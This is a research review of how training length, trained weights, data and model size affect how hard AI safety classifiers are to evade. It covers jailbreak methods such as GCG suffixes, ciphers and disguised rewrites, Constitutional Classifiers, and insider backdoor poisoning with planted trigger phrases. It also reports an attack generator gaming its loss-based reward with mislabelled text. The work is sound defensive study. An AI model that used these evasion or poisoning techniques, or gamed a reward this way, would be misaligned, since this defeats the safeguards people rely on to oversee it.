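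Isoperimetry is also a strong assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, but the resulting bound is much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives that bound as n^(1/d), which is only 1.15 for a million examples in 100 dimensions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) keeps more of the original structure and covers several cases, including training examples that depend on one another. This case is relevant to safety datasets, which often contain many rewrites of one prompt.

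Bubeck and Sellke also had to limit the size of the weights, since they found a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates the bound. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the bound holds for common two-layer networks without this limit. In these networks, a smooth fit to noisy labels takes about one hidden unit per training example.

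The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any verdict. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different verdict. If a classifier fits its training data clearly better than any classifier of its kind could fit new data, this distance is at most about √(p/nd), again ignoring constants. In the example above, that is 0.1 for 10 million weights and 1 for a billion. This measure also suits classifiers built from language models better, because self-attention, a central component of those models, generally has no finite Lipschitz constant.

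In all these results, p counts only the weights that training can adjust. If developers freeze an 8-billion-weight language model and train 10 million weights on top of it, p is 10 million. A larger frozen model might provide more reliable cues, but it would not loosen the bound.

### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

Whether better generalisation also makes a classifier harder to evade depends on which inputs the attacker can send. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, distinguish attacks that produce realistic inputs from attacks that don't. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, varying position, size, slant and rotation. An attack that changes only these properties produces another realistic letter, while an attack on individual pixels usually adds faint noise that no font would create.

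Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 correctly labelled images. As the training set grew, error on new images fell, and so did the success rate of realistic attacks. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except when the networks had adversarial training. They conclude that mistakes on realistic inputs are generalisation errors found by deliberate search.

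Training on realistic attacks improved ordinary accuracy, especially when there were few images. Training on pixel attacks made the task harder, and those networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same ordinary accuracy. If text behaves similarly, training a safety classifier on fluent prompts it misses should also improve it on ordinary traffic, while training on strings of random characters might use up data and capacity for a narrower benefit.

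A fluent harmful prompt is realistic in that a person could have written it, so a classifier that lets it through has made something like an ordinary generalisation error. But whether a prompt is realistic in Stutz and colleagues' sense depends on where the training data came from. A request for a nerve agent recipe written as a Bangla folk song is fluent, yet a mostly English dataset may contain nothing like it. Missing that prompt is an error under distribution shift, and training on another million plain English requests might not help. Generalisation theory therefore gives the most hope for fluent prompts of kinds the training data covers, though an attacker can still search for the rare ones that pass.

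Stutz and colleagues also dispute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues derived. They argue that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' task changes the input so much that it truly belongs to the other class. The objection is weaker for safety classifiers, because rewording a harmful request doesn't make it harmless.

### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the theorems on memorisation describe the effects of fitting a fixed dataset exactly, while those on data and model size cover what a robust classifier would need. We can compare their predictions by increasing the tightness of fit, the amount of data or the model size while keeping the other two constant.

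| Raised alone | Prediction from memorisation | Prediction from the cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | More errors near wrong labels once the classifier fits them; a small loss in some linear models with clean labels | No new information about the task; below the noise level, a small model has to become steep |
| Model size | No help where wrong labels lie close to many other inputs | A smooth fit becomes possible, but training may not find it |
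| Training data | More wrong labels to memorise, if their rate stays the same | A robust classifier becomes learnable, but fitting the noise smoothly takes more weights |

The two sets of theorems largely agree about longer training, and neither gives a reason to train past the noise level. More and colleagues add that training error is a poor guide beyond that point. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, 10% of them are randomly flipped, and a model with L = 1 fits them all. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.1, the model's squared error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training set but at least 0.36 on new data. Most of that gap comes from noise in the new labels, which no model can predict. Low error on training attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but the gap alone doesn't show that the classifier has become easier to fool.

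With more data, a classifier's robustness depends on how it handles the noise. The ten-example classifier becomes robust because it averages its examples, which cancels out their random parts. Memorising each wrong label does not cancel the noise in this way.

The predictions for model size differ because the theorems assume different spacing between examples. In Bubeck and Sellke's setting, training examples are typically far apart, so a large model can fit a wrong label by changing its output only near that example. Sanyal and colleagues consider tight clusters, where no model of any size can smoothly fit both a wrong label and its correctly labelled neighbours. Safety datasets may contain such clusters wherever several wordings of one request have conflicting labels. For those requests, correcting the labels should help more than using a larger model.

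## Experiments that vary training length and the number of trained weights

The theorems suggest that training for longer on the same data can make a classifier easier to fool. Researchers can test this by keeping the data fixed, saving copies of the classifier during training (checkpoints) and attacking each one. Rice, Wong and Kolter did this with image classifiers in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Few researchers have done it with safety classifiers, so the clearest evidence about training length still comes from image classifiers.

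### Robust overfitting on images

Rice and colleagues used adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss on the worst allowed version of each training image:

minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y )

Here x is an image, y is its label, and δ is a change to the image that must stay within a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε was 8/255, so an attacker could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range.

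For each image, the training loop starts from a random change and computes which way to move each colour value to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change beyond the limit, and repeats. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The loop computes these attacks against the current network, so they are new in every epoch (one pass over the data).

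Error on attacked new photographs was lowest, at 43.2%, soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight adjustments. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although error on attacked training photographs kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. The same thing happened on photographs of house numbers (from 39.0% to 45.6%), on a 100-class version of the small photographs (from 71.9% to 78.6%) and on the large ImageNet collection (from 62.7% to 85.5%, though the last figure varied a lot between epochs). Reducing the adjustments more gradually did not prevent robust overfitting.

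Checkpoints from one run share the same network, images and attack method, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of fit. The result supports the memorisation view when the classifier is fitted to attack examples. The networks overfitted even though they never saw a fixed set of attacks, so a safety classifier trained repeatedly on the same recorded jailbreaks might memorise them more easily. But the attackers in these experiments could only make small changes to pixels, and a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes has no false-positive rate to hold constant.

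Using a larger network also fits the training data more closely, but unlike longer training, it made networks more robust. As Rice and colleagues widened their networks, the lowest error under attack during training kept falling, though at every width the error rose again by the end. The gain from width cannot be credited to fit alone, because a wider network can also represent smoother functions, which a robust fit to noisy labels requires according to Bubeck and Sellke's theorem.

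### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out examples instead of the last one. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training photographs to choose the checkpoint and compared early stopping with other common remedies for overfitting, using a smaller network.

| Remedy | Lowest error under attack during training | Error under attack at the end |
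|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Masking part of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images and labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Adding images labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the last column gives the error of the checkpoint it selected. No other remedy had a lower error at the end of training. Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting, and penalties strong enough to remove it made the network fit too loosely. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. Because that remedy adds data, its result is weak evidence about the effect of fitting the original data more or less closely.

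Early stopping also explained most of the apparent progress of newer training methods. A method called TRADES had a published error of 43.4% under attack, which looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. But with the same network and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% when Rice and colleagues used its best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. A comparison of two safety classifiers could go wrong in the same way if only one team stopped training at a good moment.

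### What causes robust overfitting

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two main factors from earlier experiments: a sharp loss landscape, in which a small change to the weights greatly raises the loss, and memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly. It adds that early stopping and averaging weights across several checkpoints help only partly.

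*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that several kinds of overfitting share one cause, which it calls over-memorisation. In ordinary training, when some examples that a network predicted with high confidence were removed from the training set, their loss rose by only about 0.01, so the network had apparently memorised them. In adversarial training, networks likewise became highly confident about an image and its attacked version together.

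Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it was milder when the limit on changes was 2/255 than when it was 8/255. The paper proposes an explanation based on the features of each class and notes that other researchers blame label noise. Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because Donhauser and colleagues found robust overfitting in linear classifiers with clean labels. More and colleagues list other possible causes, including unstable training and limits on what networks can represent.

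Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) examined prompt tuning, which usually trains a small set of input vectors and freezes the rest of the model. When the prompts were trained adversarially, models that link images and text had a higher loss under attack on new classes than on the training classes. The gap appeared at every learning rate tried (the learning rate scales each weight adjustment) and at every training length from 50 to 200 epochs. However, part of the gap may come from the distribution shift to new classes rather than from overfitting.

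### Training 2% or 100% of a safety classifier's weights

The closest experiment on text varies the number of trained weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight of a language model, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to the original. In this experiment, LoRA trained about 8 million weights and full fine-tuning trained 396 million.

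Alderete and colleagues used two versions of Ettin, a language model with about 400 million weights. The encoder version reads a text in both directions, while the decoder reads it from left to right. Both learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe from the same 29,095 examples in the human-labeled dataset Aegis 2.0. Some classifiers gave their answer through a new classification layer, some wrote a one-word verdict, and some wrote a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They ran each combination of version and answer format with 15 random seeds, or nine where the model wrote reasons.

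The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The familiar test used 1,709 other prompts from Aegis 2.0. Alderete and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 15,000 synthetic prompts from WildJailbreak, about 60% of them adversarial rewrites. They also used 15,000 prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful but are harmless. All figures in the table are percentages.

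| Model and output | Training | Familiar prompts | WildJailbreak | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Familiar prompts in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification layer | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 69.0 |
| Encoder, classification layer | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 27.1 | 75.3 |
| Decoder, classification layer | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| Decoder, classification layer | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 57.6 |
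| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 62.3 |
| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 29.1 | 74.4 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 74.1 |

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on WildJailbreak by 2 to 6 points in the three comparisons without reasons. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference, at least for the classifiers with a classification layer. The fully fine-tuned encoder gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one about 77% of the time, compared with 71% under LoRA. The figures for the decoder were 60% and 56%. But WildJailbreak is a fixed collection, so these results measure error under distribution shift, not under adaptive attack.

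The results on harmless look-alikes are harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning flagged fewer of them in the same three comparisons, but the rate varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points. The fully fine-tuned decoders also caught fewer toxic prompts than the LoRA versions (72% to 74%, against 78% to 82%), so part of their advantage on look-alikes came from flagging fewer prompts overall.

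Writing familiar prompts in capitals leaves their meaning intact, but it lowered the balanced accuracy of every trained classifier by 8 to 23 points. On the encoder, full fine-tuning lost less than LoRA. On the decoder with a classification layer it lost more, going from about 3 points ahead of LoRA to 3 points behind. Accuracy on normally written prompts was a poor guide to these losses. The fully fine-tuned decoder that wrote only a verdict scored 1.3 points below the one that also wrote a reason on normal prompts, but 12 points below it on prompts in capitals. Balanced accuracy does not separate harmful prompts that got through from false alarms, so the 23-point loss does not by itself measure evasion.

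### Whether a closer fit explains the difference

Alderete and colleagues do not report training loss for the two methods, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning fitted the training data more closely. It trains fifty times as many weights, which usually makes a closer fit possible. But the LoRA runs followed earlier research in using a learning rate ten times as high, which was a poor choice for the encoder. On validation data, LoRA scored 83.6% at that rate and 86.9% at a quarter of it, while full fine-tuning's score barely changed.

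When Alderete and colleagues tuned both learning rates in the same way and repeated the test on familiar prompts, the encoder scored 84.4% with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning. They did not repeat the WildJailbreak test, where the 6-point advantage might also disappear with the same tuning. If it did, the advantage would have come from optimisation, not from the number of trained weights.

The classifiers also had little opportunity to memorise. They were trained for only one epoch, though some prompts appear more than once in the dataset, whereas robust overfitting on images appeared after a hundred or more epochs. Accuracy on familiar prompts was still rising at the end of training, but each later checkpoint had also been trained on more data. The classifiers could not have fit the training set perfectly, because 165 prompts appear in it with both labels.

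Changing what the decoder learned to write had a larger effect than changing how many of its weights were trained. Training it to give a reason after its verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points with LoRA and 11 with full fine-tuning. Ministral, an 8-billion-weight model, wrote the reasons after seeing each prompt and its human label. Because the classifier gives its verdict first, the reason can only help during training. In further LoRA runs, replacing every reason with the same sentence removed the gain on familiar prompts, while using reasons from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of it. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since the decoder that wrote only a verdict did better on familiar prompts at a lower learning rate.

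Ministral also served as a classifier, with instructions but no training on Aegis 2.0. It scored 76.8% on familiar prompts, below every trained classifier. On WildJailbreak it scored 77.7%, above all of them, and it flagged only 2.6% of the harmless look-alikes. Ministral is about twenty times larger than the Ettin models, and its earlier training may have included the test prompts, so this doesn't show that fitting Aegis 2.0 made the small classifiers easier to evade. The untrained Ettin encoder did no better than chance on WildJailbreak, and full fine-tuning raised its score to 69.6%. But classifiers that scored better on the training distribution did not reliably handle jailbreaks better.

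### The missing experiments on safety classifiers

Few published studies vary a safety classifier's epochs, regularisation or choice of checkpoint and then measure evasion. This is the main gap in the direct evidence. Several studies do part of this, mostly with detectors of prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an AI system will read).

Longer training can leave accuracy on held-out examples almost unchanged. *DriftNet* (2026) describes an injection detector whose training loss kept falling after about epoch 23, reaching 0.007, while its validation loss fluctuated around 0.1. Validation F1 stayed at 0.99, and the false-alarm rate on difficult harmless examples stayed near 1%. The detector had become overconfident without making noticeably more mistakes. The Gemini probes similarly showed at most mild overfitting after 1,000 epochs. These figures don't measure whether the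 later checkpoints were easier for an attacker to fool.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, changed regularisation and training length while developing a small jailbreak detector. Stronger regularisation, which loosens the fit, raised F1 by 0.048 on the same data. Licensing problems later forced them to remove some data sources, which lowered F1 by about 0.16, and training for more epochs on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The tests were small and included no attacks adapted to the detector, so the results are weak evidence about evasion.

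Probes take little compute to retrain, so they suit this kind of experiment. A probe with enough inputs can memorise its training data. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one with 107,520 inputs that separated its training examples perfectly even after the researchers had shuffled the labels, but did no better than chance on correctly labelled test examples. The researchers also trained the probe on the real labels with six strengths of regularisation, but left adaptive attacks to future work. They expect that an attacker with access to the probe's weights could defeat it.

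*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a possible reason why regularisation would help. It compares probe directions with directions found by intervention, which means changing a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. Probes with a ridge penalty came close to the intervention directions, while unregularised probes tended to pick out features that failed this test. A ridge penalty mainly reduces the weights on directions in which the activations vary least, and Hao and Zhang's linear model went wrong because it put large weights on such directions. An attacker might be able to lower an unregularised probe's score without changing what the language model does, but this experiment did not test evasion.

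Other researchers keep the training recipe fixed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a single learning rate and a single weight decay, which it describes as baseline settings, not experimental variables. *PromptShield* (2025) selects checkpoints using about 1,000 held-out examples. Its results depended somewhat on which examples were held out, particularly at very low false-positive rates. Since deployed classifiers need low false-positive rates, a study comparing epoch counts would have to repeat each run with several seeds and validation sets to separate a trend from noise.

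Training cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Alderete and colleagues spent about $89 on all the computing for the LoRA comparison, including pilots and follow-up runs on rented hardware. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch would add little. Most of the effort would probably go into developing new attacks against each checkpoint at the same false-positive rate.

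## Experiments that vary the training data

The studies of training length and trained weights kept the examples fixed. Other researchers have changed the examples, which can make a classifier harder to evade for reasons that have little to do with a closer fit. A classifier can reproduce every label in a training set of plain English requests and still have had no training on encoded ones. Adding encoded requests improves coverage, the share of attackers' techniques that appear in the training set.

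### How Constitutional Classifiers are trained

Sharma and colleagues train Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mostly on text that language models write. They start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that define harmful and harmless content. Their chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. It also lists hacking and bomb-making as harmless, because it is meant to block only chemical-weapons content.

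A "helpful-only" language model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these then change the form of the examples but keep their meaning. The label stays the same, so a single harmful request can supply many disguised versions for training.

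Some versions of the system also train on new attacks, including multi-message ones, that a helpful-only model generates from descriptions of known jailbreaks. All versions add ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. The input classifier also learns to block any attempt to set up a code with the language model, because the output classifier may not be able to decode the answer.

### More data, more transformations and larger models

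Sharma and colleagues then varied three parts of this recipe and compared the share of attacks each classifier caught at fixed false-positive limits. When they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on larger portions of the data, it caught substantially more attacks. Increasing the number of transformations generally improved detection too.

The experiment on transformations is the best evidence for coverage, because it increased the number of kinds of disguise while keeping the training text at a quarter of the full amount. Varied examples are usually harder to fit than repetitive ones, so a closer fit is unlikely to explain the improvement.

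To test the effect of model size, Sharma and colleagues trained five sizes of model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data with the same settings. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also had smaller "generalization gaps", which are mainly shift gaps because they are differences in performance between familiar and held-out attacks.

A closer fit is only one possible explanation, as in any comparison of model sizes, and Sharma and colleagues do not report training loss. However, the narrowing gap is evidence against one version of the memorisation view. If the larger classifiers had mainly memorised the wording of the training attacks, their advantage should have shrunk on unfamiliar attacks.

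General knowledge alone wasn't enough, however. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, only instructions and 32 training examples to read, and it blocked fewer attacks than Haiku did after training. Fitting the task data therefore helped, at least compared with not fitting it at all.

With the same data and settings, classifiers built from a model that had only learned to predict text also did better than those built from a finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues suspect that what the assistant had already learned about harm interfered. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons. They also found that having the classifier answer with an ordinary next word worked better than adding a new output layer, and suggest that the new layer may overfit when data is limited.

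### The held-out attacks

To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues collected jailbreak techniques from published research and their own red-teaming. They combined these with transformations such as ciphers and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons, then discarded any prompt that did not get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. They also built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts using techniques and transformations that were not among the training transformations.

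On its own, the protected model blocked 14% of the held-out attempts, and roughly 4,900 succeeded. With the classifiers, the system blocked over 95%, so fewer than about 285 succeeded, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, but they were much less precise on difficult science, flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

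The result shows that the training carried over to new disguises. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the set of attempts was fixed. Some attempts targeted systems with classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to these classifiers' outputs. The held-out attempts may also have influenced the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection, within limits on false alarms, and they describe the held-out set as a subset of that collection.

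The output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on familiar attacks, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the set was not truly out of distribution for these classifiers. Although the prompts were unfamiliar, an output classifier reads only the answers, and an unusual prompt can produce an ordinary harmful answer. Many of the held-out jailbreaks also made the protected model write worse answers, which Sharma and colleagues think looked more suspicious and were easier to catch.

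### Harmless examples and bad attack data

Harmless training examples, like attack examples, can make a classifier harder to evade. Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic examples based on the harmless rules but kept the general pool of harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by more than 40% at the same false-positive limits.

This happens because the threshold depends on how harmless requests score. Suppose a classifier was trained on many chemical-weapons requests but few harmless chemistry questions, and gives many of the harmless ones a score of 0.7. To avoid blocking them, developers have to set the threshold above 0.7, and a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If further training lowers the scores of harmless chemistry questions to 0.2, developers can lower the threshold and catch the same attack, even though the classifier has learned nothing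 new about disguises.

Sharma and colleagues separately removed harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry from the training data. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, so no single group accounted for the whole effect.

Generated attacks had mixed effects when added to the training data. They improved the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues gave to human red-teamers. But the later chemical-weapons version was trained without them, because the supposedly benign examples from the attack generator were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples may reduce performance, and they recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They say they did not test all of their advice in controlled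 experiments.

The advice is consistent with the theorems on memorised labels, because when the pipeline labels a harmless text as an attack, it gives the classifier another wrong label to fit.

### Adversarial training at different model sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested text classifiers with attacks developed against each one. They used two families of language models, Pythia (from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (from 500 million to 14 billion). They trained each classifier for three epochs on 20,000 examples. The tasks were:

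- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

The last two used only the Pythia models. Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses the classifier's gradient to find promising replacements for individual tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. A weaker attack tries random tokens, and a third, BEAST, builds a 25-token ending piece by piece. Attack success is the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into mistakes. It counts mistakes in both directions, including ordinary emails that the attack makes look like spam, so it is broader than evasion.

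Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task.

In the spam experiment, even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unattacked emails correctly, and the largest at least 99%. When accuracy is already that high, further gains are a poor guide to how hard the classifier is to attack.

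Howe and colleagues then ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts, some clean and some attacked. They favoured recent attacked examples and those with a high loss, and made the attack stronger over time. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

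Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took much more computation, so they needed more overall. A larger classifier therefore suits a developer with few recorded attacks and plenty of hardware, while a small one might be better for a developer with a fixed computing budget.

Each round added both new attacks and more training, so the improvement over rounds can't be attributed to a closer fit alone. The difference between model sizes is easier to interpret, because larger models gained more robustness from the same number of examples. They may have fitted the attacks more closely or learned more before this training. Robustness was still improving late in training, whereas Rice and colleagues found that image classifiers became less robust on test data when adversarial training continued too long. However, the runs here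 were far shorter and kept adding new examples.

### How attack success grows with effort

Both sides can spend more computing. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the amount the attacker spent, even after adversarial training. They describe the relation with a straight line:

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computing, and a and b are constants for a given classifier and attack. When ρ is small, this means that ρ is roughly proportional to κ^a. If a were 0.5, for instance, an attacker would have to spend four times as much to double a small success rate. A more robust classifier can have a lower b, so that every attack starts from a worse position, or a lower a, so that extra spending brings the attacker less.

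At any given model size, attackers had the advantage. When a developer doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. But larger models took more computing to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models with at most about 12 billion weights, and their GCG attacker can read the classifier's gradients, which someone attacking a commercial product usually can't do.

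### Attacks that were missing from training

Howe and colleagues also tested whether resistance to one attack carried over to attacks that used a different method or placed the added text in a different position.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | All sizes became more robust, roughly in line with their robustness to GCG |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Success against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%; larger models gained less |
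| GCG at the end | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the beginning | No size reliably resisted the attack |

The last two tests used the same attack method as training and changed only the position of the attack text. Larger models resisted the attack better when the text moved slightly, so they had learned something more general than "ignore strange words at the end". But this defense failed at every model size when the text moved to the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed because it required a lot of compute.

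Larger classifiers could therefore learn more from a given set of attacks, but their size did not make up for missing examples of a quite different kind. The obvious response for a developer would be to train on attacks at the beginning and middle of the text as well. Fitting the existing attacks more closely seems much less promising, because none of them appear in those positions.

Howe and colleagues found that training on random tokens helped small models more than large ones when they tested the models with GCG. They suspect that the small models were relying on crude rules that even weak examples could correct. Large models may need stronger attacks to benefit much from adversarial training.

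### Training against a learned attacker

GCG produces strings that few people would write. Another approach is to train a language model to write fluent prompts that a classifier gets wrong. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) did this for a guard model with only 300 million weights in their Apple paper, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*.

They first trained the guard model and recorded its loss on every example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, then kept the remaining examples with above-average loss as "hard but learnable". They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and continued training the guard model on those. In another version, they trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text on which the guard model had a high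 loss.

The table shows results on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. F1 depends on the threshold, while AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. Higher is better for both.

| Training data for the guard model | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With examples from the trained generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
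| With examples from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After repeating the reward stage | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The trained generator improved the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts but lowered F1, which suggests that the old threshold no longer suited the new scores. On the other three test sets, F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.04. Adding the reward did not help, and repeating it made both the ranking and F1 clearly worse.

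When Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts, they found out why. The reward depended only on the guard model's loss, so the generator could earn it by writing harmful text when asked for a safe prompt, and safe text when asked for a harmful one. The guard model had a high loss on these examples because their labels were wrong, and training on them taught it the wrong labels. An attack generator therefore needs an independent check of the label, or it may produce label noise.

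Their cleaning experiments also support removing bad examples before fitting the rest. When they removed a cluster of examples whose loss stayed high during training, F1 improved on all four test sets, for example from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard, but AUPR fell slightly on two. Loss can also stay high on examples that are rare but correctly labelled, which a safety classifier most needs to keep.

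Adding data indiscriminately was less successful. Going from 100,000 to 1 million synthetic examples raised F1 on WildGuard from 0.776 to 0.855 but lowered it on ToxicChat from 0.589 to 0.554. Ilin and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.77 on ToxicChat with a smaller set that kept only the synthetic prompts resembling real ToxicChat validation examples. This filtering made the training data more like the test data, so it helped with familiar prompts but might reduce coverage of unfamiliar attacks.

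Before choosing their small guard model, Ilin and colleagues also compared it with one of 7 billion weights, which did slightly worse on both datasets they tried. This conflicts with the size trend in Constitutional Classifiers, but the comparison involved only two models, and neither faced attacks developed against it. All the study's results come from ordinary test sets, so they show how generated data affects accuracy but provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

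### Retraining on newly discovered attacks

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) applied adversarial training to classifiers that judge story continuations. It lists harmless continuations that all four of its classifiers flagged, including one in which a boy who has just cut himself says it doesn't hurt and goes on practising. Since all four made these mistakes, the cause was probably something they shared, such as their training data, rather than an accident of one training run.

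More recent systems repeat the process after deployment. Rapid Response, a method Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates synthetic training examples from newly discovered jailbreaks and uses them to update a classifier. *Rapid Poison* states that Anthropic's deployed safeguards use this method, and warns that attackers may be able to insert corrupted examples into such a pipeline.

Rapid retraining improves coverage only if the generated variants resemble what attackers try next. In preliminary experiments with a related method, Sharma and colleagues trained language models to refuse red-teaming attacks that had succeeded, but this training did not reliably generalize across settings, such as from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers, which they could update quickly by changing the constitution and generating new data.

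### Errors that someone plants in the data

Someone can also mislabel training data deliberately. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether an insider could create a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes a classifier pass harmful requests. They trained classifiers for biological harm on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, plus up to 32 planted ones. They built each classifier by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights using LoRA, and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

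With 32 planted examples, almost every harmful request containing the phrase got through, even when the training set held four times as much correct data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had already studied whether more data dilutes poisoning in language model pretraining. Anthropic reports that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

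At the largest size, the 32 examples made up about 0.1% of the classifier's training set. A classifier that fitted everything else and ignored them would have had a training error of about 0.1% and no backdoor. Fitting those examples too would reduce the error to zero but let anyone who knows the phrase evade the classifier. A closer fit is harmful in this case because the remaining errors are ones the classifier should make.

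Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. This ability helped Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers learn to resist attacks, but it could also help a classifier learn planted errors.

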